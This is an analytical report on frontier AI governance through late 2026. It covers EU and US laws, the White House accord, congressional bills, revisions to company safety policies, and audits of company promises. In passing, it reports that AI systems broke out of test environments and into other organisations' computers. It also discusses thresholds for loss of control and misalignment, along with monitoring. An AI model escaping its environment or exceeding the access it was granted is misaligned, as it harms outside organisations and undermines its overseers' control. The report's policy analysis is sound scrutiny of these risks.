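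The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they must study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission can demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, or have the model taken off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

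The Act delayed the Commission's power to fine these developers until August 2026, so by December the Commission had held it for only four months. The Act's effect on the companies' behaviour is hard to separate from what they were doing anyway, because experts drafted the code with their existing safety policies in mind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that countries and US states now agree on the broad outline of frontier regulation but still disagree about definitions and scope.

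| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it adds for a leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | Reports to the government on large training runs and test results |
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | A duty to withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Incident reports, regular reports on internal use, and fines for breaking its own framework |
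| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit of compliance |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Oversight by a regulator that can fine it or remove its model from sale |

Only the vetoed bill would have directly prohibited developers from releasing a dangerous model. Current American laws require companies to write down their practices, follow them, and report when they fail. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but the developer first judges whether the model is safe enough.

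### The accord and the talks with China

In the summer of 2026 several AI systems broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members cited such incidents when they urged their leaders to speed up AI bills, as ExecutiveGov reported. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House.

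The accord is voluntary and, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies added dates. Each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and would have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reported that, according to the White House, each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the end of January.

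The accord from the December meeting has firmer deadlines than the 2023 promises to the Biden White House, and it adds a check by someone outside the company. But the company picks and pays that person, and can leave the accord without a penalty. The accord is not a binding rule, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

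A few days before the accord, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the two leaders met again in China that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its aims were for the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

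Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement resembles one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covers a civilian company that loses control of its own model.

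The word "superintelligence" in the titles of the accord and the dialogue is weaker evidence of concern than it seems. Writers in the pessimists' circle use it to mean a system far more capable than people, but VOA, the US government's broadcaster, now uses "SI" as a general replacement for "AI", and its article is about battlefield decision tools. Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said the United States opposes any global regulation of it.

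### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

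That result seems to answer whether people who worry about AI would vote on it, which the September polls had left in doubt. But the question combined two subjects. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, traced much of the anger to data centres, which local residents can oppose without any view on whether AI might escape human control. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the swing against Republicans, although he wants strong AI laws and so has no reason to play down the issue.

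Campaign groups with opposite aims also spent heavily. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and gets some of its funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, a rival group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its success rate was higher mostly because it supported many candidates in safe seats.

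Legislators who take on the AI industry may now face well-funded opposition but also receive well-funded support. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier bills, won a seat in the House. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

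### The bills before Congress

The most drastic proposal came on 23 September, before the elections, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

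The bill's supporters have defined the systems it would ban in different ways. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, describes a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the bill also includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the ban would cover AGI, which the leading companies say they are trying to build.

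For the first time in the record since 2023, members of Congress proposed what Yudkowsky had said would be needed, a halt with penalties and a policy of seeking the same halt abroad. The sponsors knew when they wrote the proposal that a Republican Congress would not pass it. Its odds will be better in the next Congress, but still not good.

Other members want to regulate development without stopping it. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and bar states from adding their own in those areas. In November Trahan was rewriting it to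 preserve stricter state laws and require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, as Lau and colleagues reported.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer. The bill would give the government a power it lacks today, but officials would need strong advance evidence of a harm that has never happened. Yudkowsky's complaint was that such evidence would come too late. The draft would also override some state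 laws. At the end of November Amodei published broader principles for legislation, and Casar replied that only a ban would be enough.

Several AI bills were circulating in Congress in early December, with no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should replace state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee.

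Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin calculates that if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. He thinks 60 votes is probably within reach but an override is not, at the present level of concern, unless sponsors water the rules down. He expects more from narrower measures with wide support, such as protection for whistleblowers and controls on chip exports. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomed the same obstacle because it should produce lighter rules.

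California may move sooner. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from experts he had convened in September. The experts want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing both during training and before release. They also want it to be able to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and to cap the use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature has not yet made these recommendations law, and Newsom had vetoed a shutdown requirement two years earlier.

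### The five claims against this record

The prediction that officials would keep dismissing the danger is wrong as a general statement. In an official text in 2024, ministers from 27 countries described a model that deceives its overseers, and European and Californian law now requires companies to study or report this risk. The prediction holds up better for the US presidency since January 2025. Trump rescinded the one federal order that applied, his administration challenged state laws, and in 2026 he first responded to calls for a slowdown by rejecting them. One government can still matter more than the other 26 if the leading developers all operate under its jurisdiction.

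Yudkowsky's claim that no agreed signal would come has held so far, because governments have not agreed that any event or test result obliges them to act. They promised in Seoul to propose thresholds but did not deliver them. Grace had expected people to act without a signal, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union did so, passing binding rules in 2024 and 2025. At that time summit texts were shifting away from catastrophic risk, and no AI system had yet broken into a company's computers.

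The effect of incidents is harder to judge. Baker Botts observed that the incidents of 2026 had caused no mass deaths and no billion-dollar losses, yet within months they had led Congress to consider a ban on superintelligence and California to consider an emergency shutdown power. Hobbhahn had imagined that legislators would disregard a thousand deaths. Events better fit Schubert's guess that a new kind of accident would alarm people more than its size warranted. As of December, however, no government had enacted a binding rule that it had not already been considering. California's new laws on AI auditors and independent verification, which Newsom signed in 2026, began as bills in 2025. If the test is whether an incident has led to an unplanned law, Soares has not yet been proved wrong.

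Government records give little direct evidence on whether developers press on without serious precautions, because most of the new duties require companies to document precautions they had already adopted. The claim that any response would be inadequate can at least be compared with the standards governments set for themselves, and they fell short of those they set in Seoul. "AGI Ruin" demanded a worldwide halt. No government has come close to achieving one, and the only bill that attempts it faces a veto.

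Heads of government gave AI risk less attention after 2023, then more again in the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI systems attacked real companies and an election approached. In between, work continued where it was someone's job. The British institute kept testing models under a new name, the scientists led by Bengio kept writing their report, and Wiener introduced a weaker bill the year after his first one failed.

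## Company safety policies and their revisions

Most laws now covering frontier developers require them to publish a safety policy and follow it, so the strength of those laws depends partly on what the companies choose to promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic alone has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, and the changes matter as much as the original text.

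### From threshold to consequence

A safety policy begins with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus. The developer tests its models for that ability during development and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add certain safeguards or stop. The policy also names the people who decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

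Testing is the weak part of these policies, because a model can fail a test it is able to pass if the testers prompt it badly. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. Its first policy had also called for a safety margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in training scale. Anthropic found that its tests in one area were not designed for this, and that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods.

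OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra shows the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach its High threshold need safeguards before release. Models that reach its Critical threshold also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a sophisticated attack on them, with little or no human guidance.

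In August 2026 OpenAI's unreleased model Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release. On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and set out stronger safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews such evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

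So the threshold had an effect, and OpenAI acted before it was certain. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and approved the safeguards, and the outside testers had no veto. OpenAI was also still deciding what a Critical model required when one arrived. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The post added that cybersecurity was the only category in which a threshold triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developer's.

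### How the policies spread

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on the levels biologists use for handling dangerous germs. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which had helped with the policy, later became a separate nonprofit called METR. OpenAI published a policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to do so in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes DeepMind's version, which relies on "critical capability levels" much like the other companies' thresholds.

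Four days later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to define the threshold at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and publish both before the next summit. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below the threshold. The companies set their own thresholds, but the promise has no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead.

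The date of the February 2025 Paris summit had some effect, as Meta published its policy and DeepMind its second version in the week before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies while Anthropic's version 2.2 was in force, so at least four of the Seoul signers had published nothing that METR counted.

The later policies vary in which risks they cover and how they measure them. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched rivals' models might never reach them. Meta's first policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. xAI's policy did cover loss of control. It measured that risk partly by how often a model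 lies on a published test called MASK, and would accept any rate below 50%.

Contrary to the prediction, developers have not ignored the danger in their written policies. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI for AI that improves itself, and DeepMind for models that might undermine human control. These are close to the scenarios that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the companies described them in public rules before any law required it.

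### The duty to stop

The table compares the duty to stop in each company's first policy with a later version.

| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency | 2026: no duty to halt a dangerous model if a rival has already released a comparable or better one |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays above "high" after safeguards | 2025: halt at Critical until the company has specified safeguards, but requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
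| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or add further checks, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: a response plan may include a hold, and adopting some measures may depend on whether other developers do |

All three companies now take account of what their rivals do. Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its rules only if someone like a rogue state was racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version was more permissive, with a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. The February 2026 change was therefore less sudden than the headlines suggested, though it made what had been a footnote exception central to the policy.

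OpenAI added its rival clause in April 2025. It said that before changing its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause, along with complaints that OpenAI had made its tests for political manipulation and disinformation voluntary.

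Google DeepMind made the most general argument for letting safety measures depend on what rivals do. In the second version of its safety policy, it reasoned that one company's security measures do much less good if others do not adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also said that if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate government authorities. That would get the warning outside the company, but "aim to" leaves the company a lot of discretion.

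The case for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what already exists. If one company's chatbot can already talk an amateur through making a pathogen, a second company protects few people by withholding a similar model, because the amateur will use the first. This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping their developers' control and causing a catastrophe, training both carries roughly double the risk of training one. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise would rule out the second model if applied strictly, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

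If every company may relax its rules when one rival does, the least careful company can set the standard for all of them. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "AGI Ruin" that company rules would not be enough because restraint by the leading companies only buys time. Companies later used a version of this argument to explain why they could not promise more.

### Anthropic's third version and its critics

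In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge in its general form. The company would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

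Anthropic attributed the change mainly to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation in the United States. It had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies to write their own, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws. Some of this had happened, but the company also reported that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had moved slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thought that making specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that the company should set ambitious goals instead.

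The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's goals for its own safety work, and regular Risk Reports, which some outside experts are meant to review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a series of linked claims about its models, for instance that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Outsiders can check this kind of reasoning more closely than a bare statement that a model passed, but they can't learn from an argument that the risk is low what would make the company stop in the future.

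The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. But he thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments later. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In a second post he judged the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. He thought the real checks were the reports and the approvals that major advances would need from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

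He also quoted Peter Wildeford on the split between company plans and industry recommendations. Wildeford thought that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead, this would show that voluntary self-governance had largely failed. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little, and that an honest plan is better. But to argue this, they must accept that the 2023 pledge, by Anthropic's own account the most notable part of its first policy, lasted only until keeping it looked disadvantageous.

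In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free, as any company is, to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. This freedom reassures the public less than a duty to pause would, because executives will use it only if they already want to pause.

### Revisions as the thresholds came near

Frequent revision is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Nobody had written rules like these before 2023, and keeping a bad test for consistency's sake would protect no one. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it reported finishing one round of tests three days late. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The timing of some later changes is harder to reconcile with good faith.

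In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before first applying it to a model. The standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, whereas it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could stop a skilled and trusted employee from stealing files, but the change made the standard easier to meet.

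The change in February 2026 followed a similar problem. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to identify the main misalignment risks and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

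Version 3 of Anthropic's policy defined its AI research threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. It was unclear whether this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the output of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the first. The company said it was clarifying what it had meant, but this threshold is harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power and researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress. In May the company also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the change was meant to track the danger more closely.

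That autumn, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The company said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the doubling threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's finding. METR's figure concerned an unreleased internal model, but he thought the two models were close in ability.

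On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner pointed out that the system card and the filing could both be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. The filing counts against the suspicion that the company would redefine its thresholds indefinitely to avoid reaching them, but by then the policy attached to the threshold was the weaker one.

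By contrast, OpenAI moved to tighten its framework in August 2026. It said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite would bring in more monitoring and earlier safeguards. The new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that staff could not go ahead with training runs until they met the new requirements, however long that took, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported. OpenAI presented the changes as part of a wider tightening, but it announced them a month after its models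 broke into Hugging Face, so the thresholds alone might not have prompted them.

In September OpenAI also took the position that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Requiring one before training addresses a gap in threshold policies, under which developers can only test a model that already exists. The developer must first say what it expects the training to produce and how it would contain a model that turned out more capable than expected. Anthropic had found in 2024 that it could not make such forecasts with confidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

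### Who can hold a company to its policy

California's SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its own safety framework but requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its safety policy less than two months after the law took effect and published a long explanation.

A company can also decide which of its promises the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its duties under Californian and European law. According to the document, the older Preparedness Framework still governs the company's own approach, may define catastrophic risk differently, and may go beyond what the law requires. This arrangement lets OpenAI hold itself to a higher standard without legal risk, but it may also mean that the state could not fine the company for breaking the stricter promises.

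The companies have strengthened their internal checks a little. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewer. The same month, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section and raised one security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomed the tighter security but described the governance section as thin and argued that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement.

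On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a broader promise than the company's policy did. He said the company would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, in remarks quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He attached no condition about rivals. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the training delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk, so it was voluntary, as the company's policy allowed.

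## Audits of company promises, and resources given to safety

Anthropic delayed the training of its next model at the end of November 2026 and announced the delay publicly. Most safety promises are harder to check because they concern what happens inside a company, such as how staff protect a model's weights or how many people study how to control it. Researchers have compared some of these promises with what the companies publish. Much of what outsiders know about staff and computing power comes from journalists and former employees.

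### The White House promises at the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept the eight promises they made to the Biden administration. It covers 16 companies: the original 15 signers and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Nobody cancelled the promises when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order.

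The promises were worded too loosely to score, so the audit used 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a phrase in the original text.

| What the companies promised | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous behaviour, using their own staff and outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with one another and with governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models | 3 | 17% |
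| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise audio and images made by AI | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They gave the same answer in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company scored one point if that material showed it had done what the question asked, and zero otherwise.

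Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

The high average for labelling AI-generated content is a little misleading, because companies whose models made no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies whose models did make them averaged 84%, still higher than for any other promise.

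Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, yet the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (A chart in the same paper gives the software company Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The discrepancy does not affect any frontier developer.)

OpenAI, for example, scored two out of three, or 67%, on this promise. It got one point for describing research environments it had built to keep its weights secure, and another for describing a service that controls which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. It missed the third because the researchers found no evidence that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee planning to steal a model.

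OpenAI may well have such a programme. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may be doing the work without publishing it. Companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing security in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but noted that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, so the others could probably say more without harm.

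Some of the points are generous. The researchers gave Anthropic credit for detecting insider threats because its safety policy mentioned a programme for doing so, which treats a company's description of its own rules as evidence that it followed them. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight sexual exploitation, though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting such abuse there.

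The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Some of the conduct that earned points came before the promises. Meta received two points for a university partnership on climate change and a free machine learning course, and the researchers' sources for both date from 2022. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises were closer to what the early signers already did in their normal business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report some months after making such a promise, partly to show whether it had changed what they did.

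Loss of control plays a small part in these promises. The closest audit question was whether a company had tested its models for all the dangers the promises name, including a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US safety institute. By the end of 2024, most signers had not shown that they tested for this danger at all, though several did not build frontier models and had less reason to. Bostrom, by contrast, imagined developers who test carefully and are misled by the results.

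### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their general conduct instead of on one set of promises. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades into scores from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

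Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. The table shows the summer 2026 results beside the scores from Wang and colleagues and those from the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Safety index, winter 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 |
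|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F |

The leading companies have improved since the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment in 2024. Anthropic scored a C then, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Most of the improvement came before 2026. Between the last two editions, four companies' scores fell and only Meta's rose. Part of the fall may come from new indicators on military use and on how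 companies respond to serious incidents. xAI also declined to answer the survey for the first time.

All nine companies did badly on "existential safety", which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, saying that "detection is not prevention". A developer might find signs that a model is planning to deceive it and still not know how to train one that won't.

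The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have set up a lasting alternative.

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not a neutral examiner. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed that campaign's statement and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who signed the extinction statement, and David Krueger, who initiated it. Reviewers who think the danger is extreme will find most precautions inadequate, so the low grades for existential safety partly reflect their view of the danger. The criticism of particular omissions depends less on that view. For instance,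 no company had run an experiment on whether its current flagship model makes people better at causing harm. The institute also publishes the evidence the reviewers used, so readers can check it.

The survey's most informative answers are about whether companies follow their own safety policies. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its policy. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, meaning that most of the policies, processes and safeguards described were in operation. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", two and a half years after publishing its first framework and a year after revising it. Companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate their compliance, so OpenAI's answer is good evidence that it had not yet put part of its written policy into practice.

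DeepMind's answer is harder to interpret. The reviewers complained that its policy is unclear about who could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and that it doesn't provide for an independent audit. A company can fully implement a policy that requires little and still have weak safeguards.

### Why the ratings differ

OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on the White House promises, but Anthropic leads the safety index. The difference comes mostly from the promise about problems such as climate change and public education, on which OpenAI scored two out of three and Anthropic zero. Without that promise, Anthropic would have 24 points out of 27 and OpenAI 23. Anthropic is therefore slightly ahead in both studies on the matters closest to catastrophic risk.

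Meta's two results differ because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for any real step towards a promise, even if its other conduct went against that promise, so Meta gained a point for protecting children. The institute's reviewers could mark a company down for harm it had done, and Meta lost credit for failing to protect children. One reviewer called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding.

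Wang and colleagues gave a zero to companies that said nothing about protecting their weights, but the institute did not try to measure this, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Giving a zero is unfair to a careful company that keeps its security secret, while leaving the question out lets a careless company avoid being marked down.

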